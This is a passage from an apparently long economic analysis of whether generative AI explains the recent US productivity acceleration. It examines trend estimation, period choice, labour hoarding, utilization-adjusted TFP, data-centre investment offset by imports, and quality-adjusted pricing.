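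Greenspan's success supports investigating conflicts between company reports and official data, since either could be wrong. People often cite it as a reason to trust company reports over the national figures, but it is only one case, and similar reasoning could have failed if the investment had disappointed. Daly adds that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices also helped the economy of the 1990s.

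### Accelerations that faded

Estimates made at the time can also miss the end of a boom. In the hindsight estimates of Goto and colleagues, trend growth in labour productivity peaked around 2000 and then fell steeply. Estimates based only on data available at the time put the peak later, so someone using them in the early 2000s would have thought the computer boom was still strengthening when trend growth was already falling. The decline was hard to see in actual growth, which averaged 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 before slowing to 1.5 percent.

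The recovery from the 2008–09 recession produced a clearer false alarm. Output per hour jumped, and the model's real-time estimate of the trend jumped with it, then fell back. The hindsight estimate shows no comparable rise. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington policy research organisation the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that productivity rose after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 because hours fell faster than output. Such growth stops once firms start hiring again.

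Benati concluded that analysts using the best available methods would probably have missed the slowdown of the 1970s at the time and gone on assuming the earlier, faster growth rate. Estimates were too low in 1995 but too high in the early 1970s and after 2009, so the record gives no general reason to expect today's estimates to be too low rather than too high.

### Choosing the start and end dates

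Most commentary on AI and productivity compares average growth in a recent period with average growth in an earlier one, without using a trend model. The choice of periods can change the result from a large acceleration to none.

Syverson compares productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year since the middle of 2022 with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. CSIS compares 2.4 percent since 2022 with 1.3 percent in 2013–19, a lower baseline that leaves out most of the rebound from the 2008–09 recession. In *Q1 2026*, a review of the first-quarter figures, Fleming (2026) gives growth to the start of 2026 from three starting points. The table compares these three figures with the 1.5 percent average for the 2010s.

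| Recent period | Growth (% a year) | Baseline | Acceleration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mid-2022 | 2.2 | 1.5 (2010s) | 0.7 |
| From 2022 | 2.4 | 1.3 (2013–19) | 1.1 |
| Q4 2019 to Q1 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 (2010s) | 0.6 |
| Q1 2021 to Q1 2026 | 1.4 | 1.5 (2010s) | −0.1 |
| Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | 2.9 | 1.5 (2010s) | 1.4 |

The acceleration disappears if the comparison starts at the beginning of 2021 instead of the end of 2019. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent a year over the full six and a quarter years, or about 14 percent in total, but 1.4 percent a year over the last five, or about 7 percent in total. It must therefore have risen about 6 percent in the first fifteen months, during the pandemic. Syverson's rate then implies that it fell about 1 percent between early 2021 and mid-2022. Starting in early 2021 understates the growth since because output per hour was temporarily high, while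 starting in mid-2022 overstates it because output per hour was low.

The end of 2019 is the safest of these starting points, because it comes before the pandemic disturbed the figures. It gives an acceleration of 0.6 points, close to Syverson's, so the faster growth is not simply a product of starting at a low. But it also weakens the case for AI as the cause, because nearly half of the growth between then and early 2026 had happened by the first quarter of 2021, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board also judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), that the pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

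End dates matter as well, especially over short periods. Fleming reported growth of 2.9 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026. For the year to the third quarter, BLS reported 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, before the December revision raised the figure to 2.4. The two periods share two of their four quarters.

Fleming also estimates a trend of 2.5 percent for early 2026, which he calls the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. He uses the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method that fits a smooth curve through the data. In the middle of a series, the curve is based on earlier and later years, but at the end there are no later years to include, so it follows the latest figures closely. A few weak quarters after early 2026 would therefore lower the trend estimate for early 2026 as well as for those quarters.

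### What a wrong reading would cost

Congress is already using a budget forecast that includes a gain from AI. In its February 2026 projections, CBO (2026) assumes that productivity will grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI more widely. Luck says this was the first time CBO had included such an adjustment in its baseline, the forecast against which Congress measures the cost of new laws. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. Over about ten years, that adds 0.1 percentage points to growth each year.

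A lasting increase of 0.1 points in productivity growth raises tax revenue and reduces the total federal deficit over ten years by about $300 billion, according to a rule of thumb that CSIS takes from CBO's published analysis. If the AI gain never arrived, the government would borrow up to about $300 billion more than planned. The amount would be smaller if CBO assumes the gain builds up slowly, because the rule applies the full change from the start. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* puts the total deficit for 2027–36 at $24.4 trillion, so the AI adjustment equals little more than 1 percent of it.

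Much more depends on whether the whole acceleration lasts. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points, a difference of 0.7 points is worth about $2.1 trillion over ten years. Luck estimates a similar cost, $2.2 trillion, if all of the productivity growth that came from slower growth in hours disappears, and $1.1 trillion if half of the slowdown in hours reverses. These amounts would be errors in CBO's forecast only to the extent that CBO expects the recent pace to continue. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) assumes that productivity will rise faster than in the past decade, but it also projects that growth in potential output per worker will slow after 2030. The trillion-dollar figures are better read as the value of knowing the trend than as a budget shortfall.

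Faster productivity growth would also improve the budget by less than the rule suggests if it raised interest rates. CBO expects rates to stay above their average for the past decade partly because of faster productivity growth, and higher rates make the federal debt more expensive. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) considers a far larger gain than CBO does, a "once-in-a-generation" productivity shock. It finds that the shock could cut the annual deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that effects specific to AI, such as longer lifespans, could cancel more than half of that cut. CBO projects a deficit of 6.7 percent of GDP for that year, so a deficit of more than 4 percent would remain.

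Too much caution can also do harm, mainly through monetary policy. If the Federal Reserve had trusted the official figures in 1996, it might have raised interest rates to cool an economy that was not overheating, and so reduced jobs and investment. Luck recommends spending more on federal statistics, which he considers cheap insurance against an error worth trillions. More detailed data on how industries use AI would help show what is causing the growth. They would be less useful for predicting whether it will last, because most of the uncertainty that Goto and colleagues measured remained even after every revision to the figures.

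## Business-cycle effects: idle capacity, hoarded labour and a changing workforce

Much of the temporary movement in productivity that hides the trend comes from the business cycle. Output per hour can change because firms use their staff and equipment more intensively, shed workers they had kept on without needing them, or because the mix of workers and industries changes. These effects can occur without new technology and last for years. Several economists who doubt that AI explains the recent acceleration point to one of these causes instead.

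### How the cycle moves output per hour

Utilization is how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. Suppose a hotel needs 80 staff hours a day to stay open, plus half an hour for each occupied room. With 100 rooms occupied, it uses 130 hours, or 0.77 rooms per hour. With 120 occupied, it uses 140 hours, or 0.86 rooms per hour. Output per hour rises by 11 percent because more guests came. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises too, because statisticians count all the hotel's rooms as capital, occupied or not. The gain is real, but it stops when the hotel is full. Staff who work faster have a similar effect. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein 2026) groups extra effort with extra machines, because both raise output by using more inputs and neither makes workers more efficient.

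Labour hoarding means keeping more workers than current output requires, in the expectation of later demand. Suppose 100 workers at a factory make 1,000 units a day. Orders fall to 900, the factory keeps everyone, and output per worker falls from 10 units to 9. If orders stay at 900 and the factory later lets ten workers go, output per worker returns to 10. This appears as productivity growth of 11 percent in the year of the layoffs, but productivity has only returned to its old level.

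A composition effect changes average output per hour even though no worker or firm has become more efficient. Suppose 90 people produce $60 an hour each and 10 restaurant workers produce $20 an hour each, for an average of $56. If half the restaurant workers lose their jobs, the average rises to about $57.90, or 3.4 percent, even though the economy produces less. The average falls back to $56 when those workers return.

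In a recession, hoarded staff and idle equipment lower output per hour, while the loss of low-paid workers raises it. Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, found that US labour productivity used to rise in booms and fall in recessions, but turned strongly countercyclical after the mid-1980s, mainly because utilization came to vary less. Fast productivity growth alongside weak hiring has therefore been common for decades, with or without a new technology.

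### The pandemic rise and fall

The pandemic is the clearest case of a composition effect. In *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Gallin describe a mechanical surge in productivity in early 2020. Restrictions hit leisure, hospitality and other low-wage sectors hardest, and most of the jobs lost had low output per hour. Productivity growth slowed in 2021 and 2022 as those sectors rehired. Syverson likewise judges that the rise and fall was probably mostly a measurement effect from composition and utilization, and that the economy's real productive capacity changed much less.

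The growth rates that Fleming and Syverson report give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In early 2021, output per hour was about 4 percent above the level it would have reached with steady growth of 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2019. By mid-2022, it was only about 1 percent above that level.

Growth accounting removes part of this effect. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, notes that the average quality of labour rises in recessions because workers with less education and skill are more likely to lose their jobs. A TFP series that counts every hour equally therefore overstates productivity in a recession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) weights hours to allow for this, but its weights depend only on age, education and sex. A restaurant worker and a bank worker can therefore count the same, and restaurant closures can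 still raise measured TFP.

### Lower immigration in 2025 and 2026

Immigration policy may have caused a smaller composition effect more recently. In February 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* argued that tighter policy had raised average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. The headline productivity figure includes construction but not farms, so the loss of farm workers would not have raised it.

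Growth accounting can be used to estimate the possible size of the effect. Suppose businesses lose 1 percent of their hours because workers who earned 30 percent less than average leave. Labour input, weighted by pay, falls 0.7 percent. With a labour share of 0.625, output falls 0.44 percent, so output per hour rises about 0.56 percent. About 0.19 percentage points of that rise come from the change in the mix of workers. The other 0.375 points come from capital deepening, because the same equipment is spread over fewer hours.

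The official accounts suggest that lower immigration had only a modest effect through these two routes. Workforce composition added 0.1 percentage points more to labour productivity growth in 2025 than in an average year of 2007–19, and capital deepening added 0.2 points more. If lower immigration caused both increases entirely, it added 0.3 points. The true figure is probably lower because firms were also investing heavily, but it could be higher if both contributions would otherwise have fallen.

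Fleming expects a fall in the number of non-native workers to reduce hours worked, but calls the effect on productivity ambiguous. Productivity could fall if, for example, a builder who can't find labourers has carpenters carry timber, leaving them less time for carpentry.

Immigration can also distort the count of hours. Fleming explains that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants when they answer the BLS payroll survey, because they report only a headcount. They leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The BLS corrects its payroll figures each year using a fuller count drawn from those reports, so the correction can remove people who are working.

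A constant omission would lower the measured level of hours without changing their growth. Fleming thinks the omission may have grown during 2024 and 2025. If the missing share of hours rose by 0.2 percentage points in a year, the official figures would overstate productivity growth by about 0.2 points. This possibility casts some doubt on the payroll correction of February 2026, which raised productivity growth by lowering hours. But if many unauthorised workers left the country during 2025, the omission shrank and the official figures understated productivity growth.

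### The case for hoarded labour

GDP grew 2.2 percent in 2025 while employment grew only 0.1 percent. Gaps of at least two percentage points have occurred in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Economist. In an analysis for CSIS, Luck attributes the latest gap to firms letting go of workers they had hoarded.

In the national totals, Luck finds that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. Growth in capital input also slowed, which he finds hard to reconcile with large investment in labour-saving technology unless the statistics miss a great deal of intangible capital. He calculates that the slowdown in labour input more than accounts for the pickup in TFP, leaving a slightly negative remainder for technology.

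Luck then compares industries. He argues that firms kept workers on through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, which it did slowly. If firms have been reducing that excess labour since 2022, hours growth should have slowed most in the industries that had kept the most excess workers, and Luck finds that it did. The relationship is statistically significant and holds when he adds measures of AI exposure, none of which predicts where hours growth slowed. The pattern also rules out simple firing and rehiring, since hours would then have rebounded.

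Luck's last argument is that the computer boom raised output as well as productivity. Output growth rose from a norm of 3 percent a year to about 5 percent in 1995–2000. His reply to the possible objection that AI is still at the stage computers had reached in 1987–95, before the boom, is that hours were still rising then, whereas they are now falling.

The calculation from national totals is weaker evidence than it appears, because its result largely follows from the definition of productivity. If output growth stays the same and hours growth slows, output per hour must grow faster, whatever the reason. A technology that let firms produce as much with fewer staff would generate the same figures. With a labour share of 0.625, a 1.3-point slowdown in labour input should have cut output growth by about 0.8 points. Output growth barely changed, and economists disagree about why. Idle staff may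 have left without reducing output, or AI or something else may have made firms more efficient.

The comparison with the 1990s also assumes that firms today could have added workers as firms did then. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco review of the economy, reports that unemployment stayed close to 4.1 percent from late 2024 to July 2026 even as job growth declined. Li infers that the demand for and supply of workers slowed together. If firms had only been shedding hoarded workers while the labour force grew normally, unemployment should have risen. When fewer workers are available, even a technology boom may appear in the data as ordinary output growth and weak growth in hours.

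The level of productivity is harder to explain by hoarding. Releasing hoarded workers can only return output per hour to where it would have been without hoarding. If firms were carrying many idle workers in mid-2022, output per hour should have been below its pre-pandemic path, but it was about 1 percent above, and by early 2026 it was nearly 4 percent above. Hoarding could still have held down a level that something else had raised, such as the remote work and digital tools that Çakır Melek and Gallin think helped some sectors. But then the layoffs would only have revealed a gain that came from those other changes.

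Luck's industry comparison is his best evidence, and it makes some unwinding of hoarded labour likely. But an industry whose hours the BLS overstated in 2021 would appear to have hoarded labour that year and to have shed it once the error disappeared. Industries with spare staff might also be the first to cut when a labour-saving tool arrives. Most importantly, the comparison shows which industries cut back, but even a strong pattern across industries doesn't show how much of the national acceleration came from hoarding.

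### Removing utilization from TFP

Another way to test the cyclical explanations is to estimate changes in utilization and subtract them from productivity growth. Nobody records how hard people work across the economy or how many hours a day each machine runs, but in 2006 Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published a method for inferring changes in both from hours per worker. A firm that suddenly needs more output can't quickly build a plant or train new staff, so it asks existing staff to work longer and harder, and it runs its machines for more of the day. Only the longer hours appear in the data, but if a firm adjusts all three together, hours per worker can indicate how much effort and machine use have changed.

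Basu, Fernald and Kimball estimated the relationship for each industry from annual data. They relied on changes in hours that came from shifts in demand, because an improvement in technology can itself change hours and would have confused the estimate. The result is a coefficient for each industry, which gives the percentage change in utilization that goes with a 1 percent change in hours per worker. Fernald applies the coefficients to quarterly data on hours per worker, after removing movements that take longer than eight years:

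utilization growth = sum over industries of (weight × coefficient × detrended growth of hours per worker)

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − utilization growth

As an invented example, suppose hours per worker rise 1 percent above trend in manufacturing, which has a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 1.5, and 0.5 percent above trend in services, which have a weight of 0.7 and a coefficient of 1. Multiplying each rise by its sector's weight and coefficient gives a rise in utilization of 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8 percent. If TFP grew 1.1 percent, subtracting 0.8 leaves adjusted TFP growth of 0.3 percent. Half a percent of a 34-hour week is about ten minutes, so small errors in recorded hours can change the answer considerably.

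Kurmann and Sims (2019) explain in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks* that Fernald's measure of productivity assumes firms can vary hours, effort and machine use freely, while the number of workers and the stock of capital change slowly. They tested the measure in a simulated economy where they knew the true utilization. It was almost perfect under some conditions, but the business cycle distorted it substantially under others that they consider equally plausible.

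For example, a data centre employs few people, so it can run its servers much harder while hours per worker stay the same, and the adjustment will miss the change. If part-time staff leave an industry, average hours per worker rise even though nobody is working longer, and the adjustment will wrongly count this as higher utilization. The quarterly series also omits corrections for imperfect competition and for the movement of resources between industries, as the San Francisco Fed acknowledges on the page where it publishes the data.

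The utilization adjustment may not remove the productivity gain from releasing hoarded labour. Fernald lists labour hoarding among the forms of utilization that the adjustment is meant to remove, so the utilization and hours channels overlap. Luck treats them as different cyclical channels and therefore cites the adjusted series as independent support. If a firm lets idle workers go and the rest work longer hours, the adjustment will remove some of the resulting gain. If their hours don't change, the whole gain stays in adjusted TFP. Near-zero growth in adjusted TFP is therefore evidence against both AI and this second kind of layoff as large sources of growth.

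### Recent readings and their reliability

Adjusted TFP grew only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which used data from June. The San Francisco Fed's August update, which runs to the second quarter, shows that adjusted TFP fell 0.42 percent over four quarters, while unadjusted TFP grew 1.1 percent. The table gives the quarterly growth behind those figures, at annual rates in percent, with averages calculated from the unrounded data.

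| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

The figures imply that American business became less efficient at an annual rate of about 2 percent in the first half of 2026, as it adopted AI more widely. That is hard to believe. More likely, the output data were too low, or hours per worker rose for reasons unrelated to effort.

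Later data would change this result only somewhat. The annual update of the national accounts in September raised second-quarter productivity growth by 0.7 points. If all of that carried through to adjusted TFP, the four-quarter average would rise by less than 0.2 points and remain slightly negative. The strong third quarter of 2026 may not raise the average much either, because it will replace a similarly strong third quarter of 2025.

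Changes in method can have far larger effects. In 2014 Fernald made a seemingly small change to how he removed the trend from hours per worker. Kurmann and Sims compared several editions of the adjusted series over the same quarters, from 1947 to 2007. The table shows how the change affected quarterly growth in adjusted TFP.

| | 2007 edition | 2013 edition | 2014 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
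| Average growth (% a year) | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Correlation with the 2007 edition | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with output growth | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.58 means that the 2007 and 2016 editions share only about a third of their variation, although they cover the same quarters of the same economy. In research using the 2007 edition, news of better technology ahead seemed to reduce hours worked initially, but with the 2016 edition it seemed to increase them.

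The standard deviations that Kurmann and Sims report, 3.41 and 3.46 points, give the size of a typical disagreement between the 2007 and 2016 editions:

√(3.41² + 3.46² − 2 × 0.58 × 3.41 × 3.46) = 3.1 points

This figure is for one quarter at an annual rate. If the disagreements were independent from quarter to quarter, they would average about 1.6 points over four quarters. At that precision, growth of 0.07 percent is indistinguishable from −0.42 percent, and neither rules out a healthy gain in efficiency. Most revisions are smaller, since editions published after 2014 closely resemble one another. But the comparison shows how much a four-quarter reading depends on one technical choice.

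Average growth hardly changed between editions. Detrended utilization rises and falls around zero and largely cancels out over many years, so an average over several years is a better guide than the latest four quarters. In Li's averages for the business sector from the start of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in 2005–22. Capital investment and utilization together contributed 1.3 percentage points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Adjusted TFP grew 0.7 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent in 2005–22 and about 2 percent in 1996–2004.

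Investment and utilization account for about 0.6 points of the extra percentage point of labour productivity growth, adjusted TFP for about 0.2, and workforce composition for the remaining 0.2 or so. Three and a half years is a short period for this series, but Li's figures suggest that efficiency has improved slightly faster than before and far more slowly than in the computer boom.

### Busier equipment and the dispute over TFP

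Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. According to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*, he found that output per hour had grown 2.5 percent over the previous year, compared with 1.6 percent a year over two decades, but that TFP had changed little. He attributed the difference to heavier use of existing capital, such as "longer runs of factories already built", busier servers and fuller hotels. Productivity did grow faster in industries that use AI heavily, but this was already true before the pandemic.

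Syverson, by contrast, writes that the patterns he describes in labour productivity also hold for TFP. Part of this disagreement arises because "TFP" can mean a measure that is adjusted for utilization or one that isn't. Heavier use of existing equipment raises unadjusted TFP, because the statistics record more output from the same capital. It can therefore explain faster labour productivity growth with flat TFP only if TFP is adjusted. In the BLS's unadjusted figures, TFP growth rose from 0.6 percent a year in 2007–19 to 1.0 percent in 2019–25. In Li's adjusted figures, it rose from 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The acceleration is about half as large in the adjusted figures, though the comparison is rough because the periods and sectors differ.

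In the analysis that Axios quotes, Tedeschi also wrote that economists call heavier use of capital "capital intensity" or "utilization", but the two have different effects in growth accounting. Capital intensity usually means capital per worker. Raising it, for example by buying more servers, is called capital deepening and doesn't change either version of TFP. Running existing servers for more of the day raises utilization instead. Li's 1.3 points combine the two, so they don't show how much of the acceleration came from each.

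Factories do not appear to be where utilization mainly rose. If longer factory runs were driving the national figure, manufacturing productivity should be growing unusually fast. According to Fleming, it rose 1.7 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.9 percent for nonfarm business as a whole. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter, while the nonfarm business figure was first estimated at 3.6 percent. Utilization may have risen in hotels and data centres instead, but hours per worker are a poor guide to how busy the equipment is in those industries.

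Luck and Tedeschi often take the same side in the argument about AI, but they describe different changes. Luck describes firms needing fewer idle workers, while Tedeschi describes them using their equipment more heavily. Both could be happening. Luck finds that capital input slowed while output growth held up, so each unit of capital supported more output. Either heavier use or greater efficiency would produce that result, so Luck's finding is consistent with Tedeschi's account but doesn't rule out AI.

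AI can itself raise utilization. If servers are busier because more businesses are using AI, adjusting for utilization may remove part of the effect that economists are looking for. Unadjusted TFP would include that part, along with every ordinary effect of the business cycle. Adjusted TFP is the better guide to whether growth can last, because no machine can run for more than 24 hours a day. In the August data, utilization accounted for 1.5 of the 2.0 percentage points of labour productivity growth over four quarters. If that estimate is right, growth can't continue at this rate for long unless efficiency or investment contributes more.

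## Data-centre spending, imports and prices

Investment in AI could be one source of faster growth. American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres, computers and communications equipment, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026). The total includes computers unrelated to AI. Spending on this scale can raise output per hour before anyone does better work with AI, but by much less than its size suggests, because most of the equipment is imported.

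### One server in the accounts

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe a rack of advanced AI servers that costs about $4.5 million to set up. About $3 million of that goes on the servers, and the rest on land, the building, power and cooling.

If a company in Virginia imports $3 million of servers from Mexico, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds $3 million to investment and subtracts $3 million as imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure already includes, though people often mistake it for a loss.

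The other $1.5 million, apart from the land and any imported parts, adds to GDP because American builders and electricians do the work. Their hours also add to total hours worked, so installation raises output per hour only if it produces more per hour than the average job.

Some of the $3 million may also pay for American work. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made mostly in Asia, so the import price includes payment for the design. That payment should appear in GDP as an American export, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may omit some of it.

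Once the rack is running, its owner sells computing. At the prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected, a cloud company could rent it out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. Computing sold to households counts as consumption, and computing sold to foreigners counts as exports. If an AI company uses it to train a model, it counts as investment in research and development. If a law firm buys it, GDP rises only if the firm's own output does.

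Running the rack takes very little labour. Suppose 50 people operate 100 such racks, each person works 2,000 hours a year, and each rack earns $6.4 million a year after running costs. Output is then $6,400 per hour worked. Real data centres earn less when racks stand idle or customers negotiate discounts, but even a tenth of that output per hour would raise the national average. The rise would be a composition effect, since nobody outside the data centre would have become more productive.

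### Furman's 92 percent

The best-known estimate of the boom's size is an earlier one by Furman, who calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Many commentators concluded from this that AI was keeping the economy going.

The estimate leaves out imports. It also covers more than AI, including office laptops and payroll software, but omits data-centre buildings. The percentage is high partly because growth was low. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent, so any fast-growing category would have made up a large share of growth.

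Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology products from technology investment. The table shows GDP growth at annual rates in percent and contributions to that growth in percentage points.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Technology investment minus imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The corrected contribution averages 0.45 percentage points for the first half of the year, which is 28 percent of growth instead of 92 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues put the share for all three quarters at around 20 percent, although calculating it from their rounded figures gives about 15 percent.

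The correction probably goes too far in the first quarter, when companies were stockpiling imports ahead of new tariffs. A server in a warehouse counts as an import and an addition to inventories, but not yet as technology investment, so subtracting it from technology investment removes spending that was not counted there. Carpinelli and colleagues also added up the output of technology industries, which includes services from existing data centres, and attributed about 40 percent of first-half growth to them, but that figure includes a great deal of ordinary IT work.

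### The same offset in 2026

The pattern repeated in the third quarter of 2026, when productivity growth reached 4.9 percent. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) reported first estimates showing that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributed the BEA's later upward revision of GDP growth to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending.

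Imports also surged, at a rate of 19.7 percent, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). After the revision, the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and found that their contributions to growth were about equal and opposite (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026). His figures omit data-centre construction, but he notes in *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) that including it would not change the overall picture for the period the data cover, which runs up to 2025.

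Some coverage made the opposite mistake to the one in the 92 percent figure. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, cited analysts who estimated that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. But the same equipment had added a similar amount to investment or inventories. Inventories matter because companies were buying ahead of a tariff due in December, as Kommersant also reported, and inventories were one of the two main sources of the rise in investment, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). As in early 2025, Chinn's comparison may therefore understate what the build-out added, but it still gives little reason to credit data-centre purchases with the quarter's rapid productivity growth.

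Data-centre construction is likely to grow. Plans for new data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, as reported in the Chinese news summary *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026). Projects announced by May 2026 imply spending of more than $880 billion a year by the end of 2027. Delays could reduce that, since delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of the spending goes to imports.

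### What would have happened without the build-out

Subtracting imports corrects the accounting but doesn't show what the economy would have done without the boom. To estimate that, Furman used FRB/US, a large model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He put in only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed 75 percent of it was imported, including about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction.

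In the model, the build-out raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Imports account for nearly all of the gap between 1.3 and 0.3. Using the Federal Reserve paper's import share of one half would double the domestic part of the spending, though that share applies to a different total. Including the rise in AI-related share prices, which encourages households to spend, brings the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent.

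These results imply a small effect on productivity. If unemployment is 0.1 percentage points lower, hours are probably about 0.1 percent higher, so 0.3 percent more GDP means about 0.2 percent more output per hour. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year over a little more than two years.

Other investment has weakened at the same time. Furman reports that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent. Baker argues that data centres are taking construction workers and computer chips from other projects. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower housing investment has so far offset the upward pressure on interest rates from data centres.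 Some of these declines would have happened without AI, since interest rates have other causes. But any homes or factories that AI displaced count against its contribution, and they would have used far more domestic labour and materials than imported servers do.

### More capital per hour

Furman's simulation excludes any direct productivity benefit from the new equipment. Growth accounting includes that benefit as capital deepening, and imports don't offset it, because a server made in Mexico adds as much to the US capital stock as one made in Texas.

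If spending above trend rose steadily from zero in mid-2024 to 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, it totalled about 1.5 percent of one year's GDP. If each dollar of this capital produces 30 cents of output a year, enough to cover fast wear and a normal return, the extra capital adds roughly 0.45 percent to GDP, or about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the period.

Adding the 0.1 points from Furman's model gives about 0.3 points a year, less than half of the 0.7-point acceleration in labour productivity. The build-out also started two years after the acceleration. In the official accounts, capital deepening contributed less to labour productivity growth in 2025 than in 2024, when the build-out was much smaller.

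The contribution could grow as companies install more equipment. The Canadian bank BMO forecasts in *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) that real business spending on equipment will rise 9.4 percent in 2026, after 8.3 percent in 2025.

### Prices and quality

These real growth rates depend on price indexes. The BEA mostly calculates them by dividing spending in dollars by a price index, so if the index overstates price increases, the BEA will understate real growth, and vice versa.

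Suppose a million households pay $20 a month for an AI model, or $240 million a year. The next year the price and the number of subscribers are the same, but the model is 50 percent better. If the BEA treats it as the same product, real output stays at $240 million. If the BEA adjusts for quality, the price of a given amount of AI falls by a third, and real output rises to $360 million ($240 million ÷ 0.667). If the AI company's staff hasn't changed, its measured productivity is flat in the first case and grows by 50 percent in the second.

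Choosing the right quality adjustment is hard. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Using that as the quality gain would raise real output to $720 million. But that estimate measures how much computing a task needs, and a household that uses the model to write emails may hardly notice the difference.

The effect on national productivity also depends on who buys the service. When a law firm subscribes, statisticians who miss the improvement understate the AI company's output and the law firm's input by the same amount. The AI company looks less productive than it is and the law firm looks more productive, but the errors cancel in GDP. They don't cancel when households or foreigners subscribe. If these buyers spent 0.1 percent of GDP on AI services, missing a 50 percent improvement would lower measured growth by 0.05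 percentage points. The error is minor now but would grow with spending.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), by two BEA economists, explains that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. It lists measuring constant-quality prices for AI services among the main problems. Errors in measuring inputs or outputs end up in total factor productivity (TFP) because it is calculated as a residual.

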